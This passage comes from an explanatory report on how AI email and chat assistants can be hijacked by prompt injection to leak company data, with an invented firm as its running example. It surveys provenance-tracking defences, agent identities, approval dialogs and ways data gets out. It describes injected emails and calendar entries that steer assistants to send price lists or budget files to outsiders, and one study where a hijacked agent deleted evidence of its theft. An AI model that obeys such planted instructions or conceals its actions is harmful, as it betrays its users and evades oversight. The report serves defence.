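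APPA also checks a tool before it runs if the tool both reads and sends data. One such tool in the tests fetched a confidential ledger and emailed it in a single step. Software that checked only what the assistant had already read would have allowed the email.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. On a set of 20 office workflows, APPA completed 87 to 91% of runs, depending on the model and instructions. Two versions of FIDES completed 36 to 46%, and attacks succeeded against them 26 to 35% of the time. This isn't a fair measure of FIDES, because Kravchenko and colleagues configured both versions themselves and left out some of the rules that the workflows tested, such as exact recipients. Without the temporary copies, APPA's completion rate on the office workflows fell from 88% to 56.5% with one model.

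Other projects have relaxed different limits. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a helper model use tools even after it has read untrusted text, as long as each call follows the flow rules. A November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), describes GAAP, a system that records what the assistant has disclosed across tasks.

### Asking what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues published in March 2026, uses no reader sets. It tests whether the assistant would have made the same tool call if the retrieved text had been less able to give orders:

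1. The assistant proposes a call.
2. Another model rewrites the emails or pages that the assistant has read. It keeps the facts but weakens the commands, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The assistant chooses its next step again, with the same past actions and the rewritten text.
4. If it proposes the same call, the software runs it. If it chooses the same function with different details, a judge model decides. Otherwise the software blocks the call.

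In Marit's case, the assistant would probably still summarise the mail but would have no reason to search for supplier prices.

None of the four standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo. With AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67% of tasks, up from 58% without a defence, while Llama 3.3 completed 54%, down from 60%. AttriGuard was much faster than CaMeL, taking 32 seconds per task with Gemini.

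The researchers then let an automated attacker that knew how AttriGuard worked make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). Allowing 500 attempts per case didn't raise the success rate. For MELON, another defence that runs the assistant a second time, the attack success rate with Gemini rose from 0% under fixed attacks to 82% under adaptive ones. The researchers didn't run this test on CaMeL.

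Every successful attack on AttriGuard made the assistant open a particular website. The attacker reduced the instruction to a hint that more information was available there, so visiting the site looked like a sensible part of the user's task. Web requests can carry stolen data, but these didn't, and making the assistant add private data would probably take a more obvious instruction.

He and colleagues also excluded cases where the user had handed the decision to outside content, for instance by asking the assistant to complete a to-do list that an attacker could edit. Marit's request to write to an address in an email could fall into this category, so the results give little indication of how AttriGuard would handle it.

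### Checking only the doubtful calls

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, since revised with newer models) proposes a way to avoid running a model to check every action. Before the task starts, a model reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls and where each value in them should come from. Ordinary code then compares each real call with this list. If Marit asks for an email to Ingrid, the recipient must be Ingrid.

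When the code can't confirm a call, SIEVE calculates a score from four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

SIEVE approves calls that score at least 0.8, blocks those at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest. The score depends mainly on a model's judgement of how necessary the call is. A completely unnecessary call can score at most 0.3, so SIEVE always blocks it. SIEVE also rates creating a calendar event as less risky than cancelling one. Miggo's attack on Gemini showed why this is wrong for data theft, but the error has little effect because risk ratings contribute little to the score.

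With SIEVE, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.34% of the time, and the agent completed 87.6% of tasks, almost as many as an unprotected agent. On AgentLure, a harder benchmark where the right action depends on what the assistant reads, 19 of 320 attacks succeeded (5.9%), compared with 33.1% without a defence. When an attacker model that knew the scoring rules rewrote each injection once, 24 succeeded (7.5%). One rewrite is a much easier test than the 200 attempts against AttriGuard, so the two adaptive results aren't comparable.

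All 19 original successes involved delegation. In one, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and SIEVE approved it. Liang and colleagues point out that even the user might not have known what the genuine instruction was.

A check on permitted readers would have stopped this if the file's label excluded the outsider. It didn't matter who wrote the instruction, because the outsider had no right to the budget. AttriGuard and SIEVE don't check whether a recipient may see the data, so they could let Alex's assistant send the sales figures to Marco because Alex asked it to answer Marco's email.

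### Missing labels and spreading restrictions

Reader sets work only if somebody has labelled the data correctly. Many companies let all staff open files that only a few people need, so the software would treat every employee as a permitted reader. Trust labels can also be too generous. Microsoft's labels for GitHub mark everything in a private code repository as trusted, including any instruction a malicious colleague plants there.

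Another risk is that developers forget to label a tool. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the company's version of FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should be stricter. APPA records such data as unknown and blocks any action that depends on the missing label until an approved process supplies it.

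Restrictions also accumulate as the assistant reads. Marit is probably the only person permitted to read all nine of her morning emails. Once the assistant has read them, a strict system won't let it write to anyone but her in that session without an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels become useless. One remedy it discusses is to estimate how much information from each source an output contains. That would block fewer messages, but an estimate can be wrong, so the company would lose the firm guarantee that makes labels attractive.

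Exceptions would be common in Marit's job. Buyers tell suppliers every day that their quotes are too high, which reveals something about competitors' prices. Releasing restricted data on purpose is called declassification. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify data in general, because whether sharing it is appropriate depends on the situation. Prudentia instead asks the user to approve each message.

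### Which products use these methods

Microsoft has released experimental provenance tracking in two products for programmers. In GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, users must switch it on, and it doesn't yet cover all tools. Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, has included FIDES since May 2026 and comes with a sample email agent.

Microsoft has also published software that sits between an assistant and its connectors and labels the data that tools return. It supports some mail and Teams tools. Before a message goes to a Teams channel, the software can look up the channel's current members, compare them with the permitted readers, and tell the user who would gain access. For each new connector, someone has to describe the data each tool returns, write code to label it, and choose a rule.

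None of this shows that Microsoft 365 Copilot or Cowork uses reader sets, and Microsoft names no deployed mail or chat assistant that does. Google's April account of Gemini describes rule-based defences that don't require tracking who may read each item. A company that wants provenance tracking for its mail today would probably have to build its own agent and label its own data.

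## Should an assistant send mail as its user or as itself?

Companies that use AI assistants have to decide which account each assistant works in. It can act with its user's account and permissions, which is called delegated identity. It can use the stored login of the person who built it. Or it can have an agent identity, a separate account with its own permissions and address. The choice determines which files a hijacked assistant can open and whose name appears as the sender when it emails them out.

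A separate account suits an agent with one narrow job, such as answering questions about deliveries. It is a poor fit for Marit Solberg's assistant at Halden Pumps, because the assistant has to read her mail.

### Which account today's products use

Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork has a delegated identity, meaning it acts as its user. PromptArmor points out that Cowork sends email as that user and can access everything shared with them, including through forgotten shares such as old Teams memberships. According to Microsoft, most Copilot Studio connectors also act with the permissions of whoever is using the agent.

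A Copilot Studio builder can instead store their own login in a tool, and everyone who uses the agent then works with the builder's access. Microsoft recommends this for low-risk jobs such as fetching a weather forecast. But an agent that starts when an email arrives has to work this way. Triggers accept only the builder's credentials, and every action that needs a login must also use them for the agent to run unattended, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. An agent that any stranger can start by email therefore runs with an employee's access. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says builders see a warning about this before they publish the agent.

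Agent identities, which are entries in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, are newer. Microsoft's *Migrate Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID* says new agents have received them automatically since March 18, 2026. An agent with its own identity doesn't necessarily send mail as itself, because Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that the new identity doesn't change how an agent logs in. It mainly lets administrators see which connectors the agent uses.

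An agent needs a second account to have a mailbox. Microsoft calls this the agent's user account. With the right licence, it gets an email address, file storage and a place in the organisation chart. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes the feature as a preview.

A Slack app can send messages as its user or as itself, depending on which kind of token, or digital key, it presents with each request. Ussery (2026), a Slack engineer, writes in *Bot and user tokens explained* that an app with a user token posts under a person's name and can see every channel that person can see. An app with a bot token posts under its own name and follows only the channels that somebody has added it to. Ussery recommends bot tokens for most purposes. An assistant with only a bot token could not have read the API key in PromptArmor's 2024 test, because the key was in a private channel whose only member was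 the developer.

Slack also has a temporary token for automated workflows. It lets a workflow see certain private channels because the person who started the workflow belongs to them. Slack's *Tokens* calls this access "borrowed visibility". The token expires after 15 minutes at most.

ChatGPT's workspace agents can use each person's own account when they run in ChatGPT. In Slack they generally use a shared connection, because Slack can't pause a run while each person logs in, according to OpenAI. OpenAI advises companies to set up that connection with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and to give it only the access the agent needs.

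Google Workspace has a much broader option called domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act as the company's users without asking each of them for consent. An administrator grants this access. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* warns that limiting the types of data the program can reach doesn't restrict which users it can impersonate. Google advises companies to avoid the option if they can. If an assistant worked this way and the model could choose the user, one malicious email might expose every mailbox at Halden.

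Google describes a narrower form of delegation for the automated flows in Workspace Studio. Each flow gets its own client ID and only the owner's permissions that its task requires. A flow that sends email has no access to the owner's files in Google Drive.

### One malicious email in three accounts

Suppose the fake invoice email reaches Halden again, with its hidden instruction to send the current supplier prices to billing@northgate-accounts.example. Assume too that the model always follows the instruction, so the only difference is whether it sends the prices from the user's account or its own.

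Marit's assistant searches everything Marit can open and, as before, sends the price list from Marit's address.

Now suppose Ingrid, the purchasing manager, has built an agent that answers Halden's purchasing inbox and runs with her login. The agent searches everything she can open, which may include contracts Marit has never seen. The email comes from Ingrid, who may not have thought about the agent for months.

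Finally, Halden gives the purchasing agent its own account and shares only the delivery schedules with it, so the search for prices finds nothing. The attacker might still get the schedules, but those are worth much less. But if a colleague had once forwarded the price list to the agent, the agent could find it in its own mailbox and send it.

| | Marit's account | Ingrid's login | The agent's own account |
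|---|---|---|---|
| **Data within reach** | Whatever Marit can open | Whatever Ingrid can open | Whatever staff have shared with the agent |
| **Sender the recipient sees** | Marit | Ingrid | The agent |
| **Sending rules** | Marit's | Ingrid's | The agent's, which can be stricter |
| **Account in the mail log** | Marit's | Ingrid's | The agent's |
| **How to cut off access** | Revoke the assistant's connection to Marit's account | Remove Ingrid's login, which stops the agent for everyone | Disable the agent's account |

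A Google flow that could use only Marit's Gmail would fall between the first two outcomes and the last. It couldn't open the spreadsheet, but it could still send out suppliers' quotes found in her inbox.

The name on the email matters to Halden's security team, who have to work out what happened, though the attacker doesn't care about it. It also matters to colleagues and customers if the attacker makes the assistant write to them, because they are more likely to believe a strange request from Marit than the same request from an account that is plainly a machine's.

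The difference between the logs is less clear-cut than the table shows. When a Copilot Studio agent acts for a user, the audit log records the action as the user's but adds information about the agent, according to Microsoft. An agent with its own user account appears in Entra's audit logs as a user. Microsoft says these logs don't distinguish agents by default, so an investigator has to look up the account's ID to learn what it is. A separate account gives the investigator a distinct name to search for, but an assistant acting as its user can also be traced if the product records what the assistant does. OpenAI's logs, for instance, record an agent's calls to each connector.

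Google is working on the same problem. In August, it began rolling out a beta of "identity attribution" for Workspace Studio flows, along with a list where administrators can see every flow and manage its access to data (Google, 2026).

Separate accounts also make it easier to shut down many agents at once. In Entra, a company creates agents from a template called a blueprint. Microsoft says an administrator can disable every agent of one kind or withdraw a single permission from all of them. But Copilot Studio's agents all share one blueprint, so disabling agents that way would presumably stop all of Copilot Studio's agents.

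### Why sender authentication doesn't help

Mail servers use three checks to detect forged senders: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server verifies with a key the domain publishes. DMARC requires at least one of these two checks to pass for the domain shown in the email's "From" line. The domain's owner can advise receiving servers to deliver mail that fails, mark it as spam or reject it, according to SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*. The current version of DMARC dates from May 20, 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

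These checks make it harder to impersonate Halden, but a hijacked assistant doesn't need to impersonate anyone. Halden's own server sends the price list from a real account, so the email passes the checks whether it comes from Marit, Ingrid or the agent. Passing means that Halden's domain authorised the email, not that anyone at Halden wanted to send it.

The receiving server also decides what to do with mail that fails authentication. In this theft, that server handles mail for the attacker, who would accept the price list anyway.

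The attacker's original email can also pass all three checks, because anyone can register a domain such as northgate-accounts.example and set them up correctly. Sender authentication would help if the attacker had forged a real supplier's address, because Halden's server could then reject the email before the assistant read it.

### Stricter rules for the agent's mailbox

A company can restrict an agent's mailbox without restricting its staff. If the purchasing agent has its own account, Halden can stop it from writing to outsiders while Marit and Ingrid write to suppliers as usual.

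The settings Microsoft lists for agent mailboxes in Exchange include limits on sending and receiving outside mail. The limit on receiving could be even more useful, because a malicious email from outside would never reach an agent that accepts only internal mail. Microsoft also tells administrators to review how agents communicate with outsiders in Teams.

Nylas, which provides email software for developers, added a similar control in April 2026. Its *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes rules that can limit an agent to approved recipients. Nylas rejects a forbidden email before it is sent and stores no sent copy.

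Ordinary sending limits are a weak substitute because they count messages. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) describes daily limits for each mailbox and newer limits for whole companies, both meant to prevent bulk mail. One email with the full price list attached would be far below both limits.

Microsoft sets a tighter limit for addresses at onmicrosoft.com, the domain it gives business customers by default. It says a company can send only 100 messages a day to outsiders from these addresses. If an agent used one and put 100 customer records in each email, as Zenity thought possible with its replica, an attacker could still collect 10,000 records in a day.

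No public test seems to compare the same agent under a delegated identity, a builder's login and an account of its own. Google says its narrower client IDs would confine a hijacked email flow to Gmail, but this describes the design and comes without test results. Part of the argument hardly needs a test, because the wording of an email can't change whether the file server lets the agent's account open the price list.

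The rest depends on staff keeping the agent's permissions narrow and on somebody noticing when an unfamiliar account sends something odd. It's reasonable to hope for both, but they are much less certain than a file server refusing access. A new account alone wouldn't have stopped Zenity's theft if it had kept the replica's permission to fetch any customer's record.

### How the agent can answer people who can't open the file

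A separate account can also cause a leak that a delegated identity would prevent. Suppose Halden shares the supplier price list with the purchasing agent to help the buyers. A temporary warehouse worker who can't open the list asks the agent in Teams what Halden pays Brevik Valves. The agent opens the file with its own permission rather than the worker's, and answers. This leak requires no hidden instructions and violates no system's access rules.

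Microsoft warns that, without guardrails, anyone who can interact with such an agent might receive answers based on everything it can access. It calls this access "persistent" and "accumulative". Any employee can forward an email or upload a file to the agent, which may use it months later in a reply to somebody else. An agent that started with only the delivery schedules could gradually collect much more.

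To prevent this, software has to check the permissions of the person asking as well as the agent's own, much as provenance tracking checks a message's recipients. The agent could then use the delivery schedules to answer the worker, but not the price list.

Similarly, before Microsoft's Sales Development Agent replies to a customer, software outside the model removes information about unrelated deals. Microsoft doesn't enforce such checks on other companies' agents, although it provides sensitivity labels that those agents could use.

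A builder's login causes the same problem, and builders sometimes choose it for the extra access it gives users. Pentyala (2025), in *Copilot Studio configure end user authentication*, shows how to let people without access to Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, view or submit records there. This is convenient if the agent shows each person only the right records, but the database no longer enforces that limit. Microsoft warns that builders' logins can lead to oversharing, yet both kinds of login are available by default.

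With a delegated identity, the assistant could open only the worker's files, so the worker's question would fail. But delegation doesn't protect against someone who plants instructions for a colleague's assistant to read. In Microsoft's shared-document scenario, the agent reads SharePoint with the signed-in user's identity and still fetches a file the insider can't open.

### More accounts to manage

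A company could forbid builders' logins, but every tool in the affected Copilot Studio agents would then immediately require users to log in themselves. Agents that run in the background would fail because nobody is there to log in. Halden would have to rebuild Ingrid's agent or do without it.

Giving each agent its own account means more accounts to create, license, review and delete. *Agent 365 Identity* says deleting an agent also deletes its user account, but Microsoft says elsewhere that the account stays in the directory, unable to sign in, until an administrator removes it. In Slack, a bot keeps working after the person who installed it leaves the company. This is one reason Slack recommends bots, but it also means somebody has to remember to remove them.

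Microsoft says an agent's user account in Entra has no password, can't hold privileged administrator roles, and typically has permissions similar to a guest's. The login secrets belong to the blueprint from which the agent was created. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) confirms through its own tests that credentials can't be added to an individual agent identity. A company therefore has fewer secrets to protect, but a thief who stole a blueprint's secret might be able to act as any agent created from it. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft holds the blueprint's credentials, and even a customer's administrators can't use them.

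Some of the promised controls also have gaps. Administrators can set Conditional Access rules to block an agent's login from an unexpected network, for example. Microsoft currently applies these rules to a Copilot Studio agent's identity only when the agent runs in Teams, so they wouldn't cover an agent that starts when an invoice email arrives.

With so many accounts to manage, companies are tempted to use one for several jobs. If a single agent serves purchasing, sales and the warehouse, its account needs access to the files of all three. An attacker could then steal more data with one malicious email than they could through Marit's account. A separate identity reduces the damage only if the company also limits the agent to a narrow job.

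### When the assistant needs the user's mailbox

Marit's assistant needs to read Marit's inbox to summarise the morning's mail. Halden could forward all of that mail to a separate agent account, but the agent would then have a second copy of Marit's private correspondence, and other people might be able to ask the agent about it.

Halden could instead let the assistant read with Marit's permissions and send from its own mailbox. *Agent 365 Identity* describes both methods. It recommends delegated access for a user's mail and files, and the agent's own identity for sending from the agent's mailbox. If Halden also blocked email from that mailbox to outsiders and gave the assistant no permission to send from Marit's account, the assistant could still read the supplier prices but couldn't email them to the fake billing address.

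The arrangement would suit reminders and summaries for colleagues, but not Marit's letters to suppliers, who expect to hear from Marit and might reasonably distrust an unfamiliar address. The assistant could leave those letters as drafts in Marit's mailbox.

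## Do users notice when a draft leaks their data?

If Marit Solberg's assistant saves its messages as drafts, or asks before sending them, Marit is the last check on what leaves Halden Pumps, the invented manufacturer. A send confirmation, a dialog that asks a person to approve a message or event before it goes out, protects Halden only if that person reads it and notices the leak. No published experiment seems to report how often people catch email drafts that leak private data. The nearest studies suggest that reviewers miss many harmful requests, and miss more of them after a long run of harmless ones.

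### What the dialog shows

Copilot Cowork shows a preview of the email, Teams message or meeting, with a button labelled "Send", "Post" or "Create". According to Microsoft's April 2026 instructions, riskier actions also show a risk level, and users can select "Show parameters" to see the technical details of the tool call. Users can also select "Don't ask again" to skip approval for similar actions in the same conversation, or "Approve All" to accept every waiting request at once. Microsoft still listed "Don't ask again" in June, but its shorter August guide mentions neither option. In that guide, Microsoft tells users to check the recipients and content before approving, and adds that users are responsible for what Copilot does for them.

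Gemini could once only draft emails, but it can now send them from Docs, Chat and other Workspace apps. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) says that Gemini first shows a card where the user can review, edit and confirm the email or meeting. It's unclear whether the card would appear for an event with no guests, like the one in Miggo's attack. Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google product for companies, shows the user an editable form. According to Google's *Extend the assistant with actions*, the email form has fields for the recipients, CC, BCC, subject and content, and the calendar form includes the guests and description.

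Agentforce, ChatGPT's workspace agents and Claude in Gmail also ask before sending by default, but this may be changing for Claude. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace approval of each action in new sessions of most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic didn't say in the update whether a person must still approve outgoing Gmail messages.

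Even a full preview can hide a leak. It normally shows an email as the recipient would see it, so it may not reveal white text on a white background or the web address behind an image, which is where Cowork's stolen download links were. If the preview loaded the images, the data would leave before the user decided whether to send the email. An attachment is also hard to judge from its name. A safer dialog would show the text without formatting, list every outside web address, and let the user open the attached files.

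### An experiment with 960 decisions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the design of the dialog matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions an agent proposed in tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchases. Each person made 12 decisions, and half the requests broke a rule the user had set.

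In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

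Each volunteer used one of four dialogs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests denied | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| **The exact details of the action** | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| **Those details, the user's original rule and a log of every step** | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect** | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

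With the ordinary short description, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They approved far fewer when given more information, but it took longer to read and led them to turn down more legitimate work. The benefit of the final sentence is less certain because, after adjustment, the difference between the last two dialogs could plausibly be anything from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

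The task is close to reviewing an email draft, but the paper doesn't report email results separately. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests were bad. Marit would see almost only harmless drafts while trying to finish other work, so she might well do worse. In her favour, she knows Halden's suppliers, whereas the volunteers were judging invented situations.

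Applied to Marit's hijacked assistant, the best of these dialogs might look like this:

```
Send this email?
  You asked for:  a summary of today's mail
  To:             billing@northgate-accounts.example
                  (address found in an email from a stranger)
  Subject:        Invoice query
  Body:           [full text, copied from the supplier price list]
  Effect:         sends Halden's supplier prices outside the company
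```

The program that runs the tool calls would have to fill in these details, because a hijacked model can't be trusted to describe its own email. The program would also have to send exactly what Marit approved, and ask again if anything changed.

A program that can work out where an email's contents came from could also block the email. Hossain and colleagues tested this with a monitor that tracked the origin of each file. In 120 attacks on one agent, the monitor reduced the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 with no person involved. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor, compared with 104 without it. These cases were different from the ones the volunteers saw, and the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions, which a real company may not have.

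### A mail theft that most people missed

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with hijacked agents. In the email task, the agent sent personal information from the user's mail to an attacker and then deleted the evidence. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 9.3% said afterwards that they had noticed something odd or were unsure. When an alert interrupted people's work, 15% did.

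The result shows that few users notice a silent theft afterwards, even when they are working in the same mailbox. It can't show how well people would check a draft, because the agent sent the email automatically, without a draft to review.

Across all nine jobs in the study, 8.6% of participants noticed something with the general warning and 25% with the interrupting alert. Every job included an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms. The comparison between warnings is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the three group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. People who saw the alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward.

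Research of this kind also shows that a hijacked agent can mislead the person who is supposed to supervise it.

### What happens after fifty requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't prove they are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

For Anthropic's controlled test, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

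Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with its own check, and the testers weren't risking their own files. The article also doesn't give the rate at which they refused safe commands. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is the finding most likely to apply to email, because it comes from repetition, and someone who approves fifty harmless emails also gets used to clicking "Send".

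The low overall rate may carry over less well to emails, because an email is easier to understand than a computer command and people care how their letters read. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, though perhaps often because they want something different rather than because they see a danger. Marit might read a letter to an important supplier as closely as a plan, but treat the tenth delivery confirmation of the morning like a routine command.

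Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

Security researchers knew long before AI agents that people often approve prompts without much thought. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Android phones, which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions apps requested, and a 2010 field experiment in which people readily accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs. More encouragingly, a 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's design strongly affected whether it worked. Those dialogs usually described a general risk, whereas a send confirmation can show the actual message for the user to check. However, an email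 assistant may also ask for approval far more often.

People can feel confident in their review even when they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. When the automatic checks failed, people readily found the fault. When the faulty code passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

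These were programming errors, not attacks, and finding one took longer than reading an email. But a leaking email can also look finished and raise no error. The study also suggests that a visible failure makes people more attentive only briefly. People caught half of the hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

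### Five leaking drafts

Suppose that Marit catches 60% of leaking drafts. This is an assumed figure, not a measurement, and it is better than the volunteers managed with the short description. If five leaking drafts reach Marit and each outcome is independent, the chance that Marit catches them all is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The true figure depends on how similar the drafts are. If all five used the same trick, Marit might recognise either all of them or none, in which case the chance of a leak would be 40%.

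The calculation assumes that the assistant has already been fooled. A model that resists most injections would rarely produce five leaking drafts. At the 0.21% success rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, an attacker would need about 2,400 attempts on average to get five. The chance of at least one successful theft in 100 independent attempts would be 19% without a reviewer, and about 8% with a reviewer who catches 60% of the leaking drafts. A mediocre reviewer is therefore worth having with a strong model, but offers little protection if the assistant follows every injected instruction.

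### Asking only about unusual recipients

Halden could ask for approval less often so that people take the requests more seriously. Google's Workspace Studio, for example, asks for approval of steps that share data outside the company. Some users make a similar distinction themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the automated check handle all of his coding but still reviews work that affects other teams.

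Suppose that Marit's assistant sends 40 emails a day, two of them to new addresses. If it asks only about those two, Marit has far fewer requests to read, and her detection rate might rise from 60% to 90%. This second figure is also invented. The weakness is that leaks to familiar recipients would now go out without any check. If four of the five leaking drafts go to new addresses and one goes to an existing supplier, the two policies compare like this:

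| | Ask about every email | Ask only about new recipients |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of leaks to new addresses that get through** | 40% | 10% |
| **Share of leaks to familiar recipients that get through** | 40% | 100% |
| **Average number of leaks out of five** | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| **Chance of at least one leak** | 92% | 100% |

If the assistant asks users only about new recipients, every leak to a familiar recipient gets through. Under these assumptions, the rule still lets through fewer leaks overall as long as less than a third of them go to familiar recipients. As with any list of known contacts, an attacker who knows the rule can try to become a familiar recipient first.

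Halden could close most of this gap by also asking Marit when an email to a familiar recipient contains data from a restricted file. If she then had a 90% chance of catching each of the five leaks, the chance of at least one getting through would fall to 41%. This extra check requires the labels that provenance tracking uses. If the labels are reliable, Halden might block such emails and ask Marit only when the software is unsure.

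The timing of requests for approval matters as well as their number. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. 81% preferred being asked at selected points during a task to being asked only at the end, and they finished about 14% faster when asked during the task. The study shows that well-timed questions can save time, but it didn't include attacks, so it doesn't show whether they help users notice data theft. Marit had asked only for a summary of her mail, so a useful time to ask her might be when the assistant starts searching for supplier prices.

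### What a confirmation can stop

In the original theft from Halden, the assistant emailed the price list while Marit saw only a summary. If the assistant had needed her confirmation, she would have seen a request to send an email she hadn't asked for. That would have been suspicious even before she read the address, and an unfamiliar billing company is much easier to notice than a few extra figures in a letter to a regular supplier.

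The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives this some support. Some unsafe requests could be recognised from the action alone, for example because it went to a forbidden recipient. People with the full log denied 30 of 40 such requests, compared with 51 of 80 requests that also required them to understand the earlier steps. With the best dialog, they denied 33 of 40 and 58 of 80. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the groups are small.

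Supervision can help in other settings too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate visitors, people completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing a web agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the study, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added mental effort. This is only indirect support, because making choices on a manipulative website differs from checking an email for stolen data.

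A confirmation also doesn't depend on how an injection is worded. Microsoft (2026) is developing one for Copilot Studio that the builder can require for individual tools, regardless of the agent's instructions. The user can approve the call, deny it or approve calls for the whole session. The last option would bring back much of the risk, because an injection arriving later in the session could use the earlier approval.

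### When nobody sees the dialog

A scheduled assistant can be ready to send an email at three in the morning. An approval dialog still works then, but the job stops until someone answers it. Cowork marks such a task as needing the user's input. If several emails are waiting by nine o'clock, the user can easily click "Approve All" without reading them.

Cowork may instead ask for approval in advance, when the user sets up a recurring task. The user can also run the new task immediately and watch it, but that first run may be harmless, and the malicious email may arrive a week later. The user would then have approved a kind of action, such as sending a weekly report, before the leaking message existed.

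AI assistants increasingly work in the background. Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, can continue a task in a remote browser after the user closes their device (Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*). Google designed it to ask before high-stakes actions such as sending emails (Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*), but this protects the user only if Spark waits for an answer.

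If a task must send email with nobody present, Halden has to rely on limits the program can enforce on its own, such as a fixed recipient.

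## Why is messaging so hard to close as a way out?

Marit Solberg's assistant at Halden Pumps, the invented manufacturer, has to write to new suppliers, so it can't be limited to a fixed recipient. Halden therefore can't close messaging as a way out without losing much of the assistant's usefulness. The other common ways out are loading images, making web requests and running code. Most companies could do without at least some of these, although Microsoft has repeatedly failed to keep them closed in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

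### Four ways out compared

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a good guide to what a vendor can switch off. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the setting disables certain tools by fixed rules, so an injection can't make the model use them. Browsing is limited to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* adds that code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and programs, can't access the network.

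In ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, few people would miss the images, and code can still analyse a spreadsheet without network access. Losing live web access is a bigger loss. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that agent mode and deep research stop working altogether.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode can block messaging. It blocks write actions in connected apps, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, and sending an email is a write action. In company workspaces, though, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI warns that some risk may remain "through enabled Apps", so a company that keeps email enabled for its staff also leaves a way for stolen data to get out.

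| Way out | Can a company switch it off? | Is a short list of destinations enough? | What work is lost without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | Yes | Only if no listed site passes data on | Web pictures in answers |
| **Web requests** | Yes, by using stored pages | Only if no listed site passes data on | Current information and tasks on live websites |
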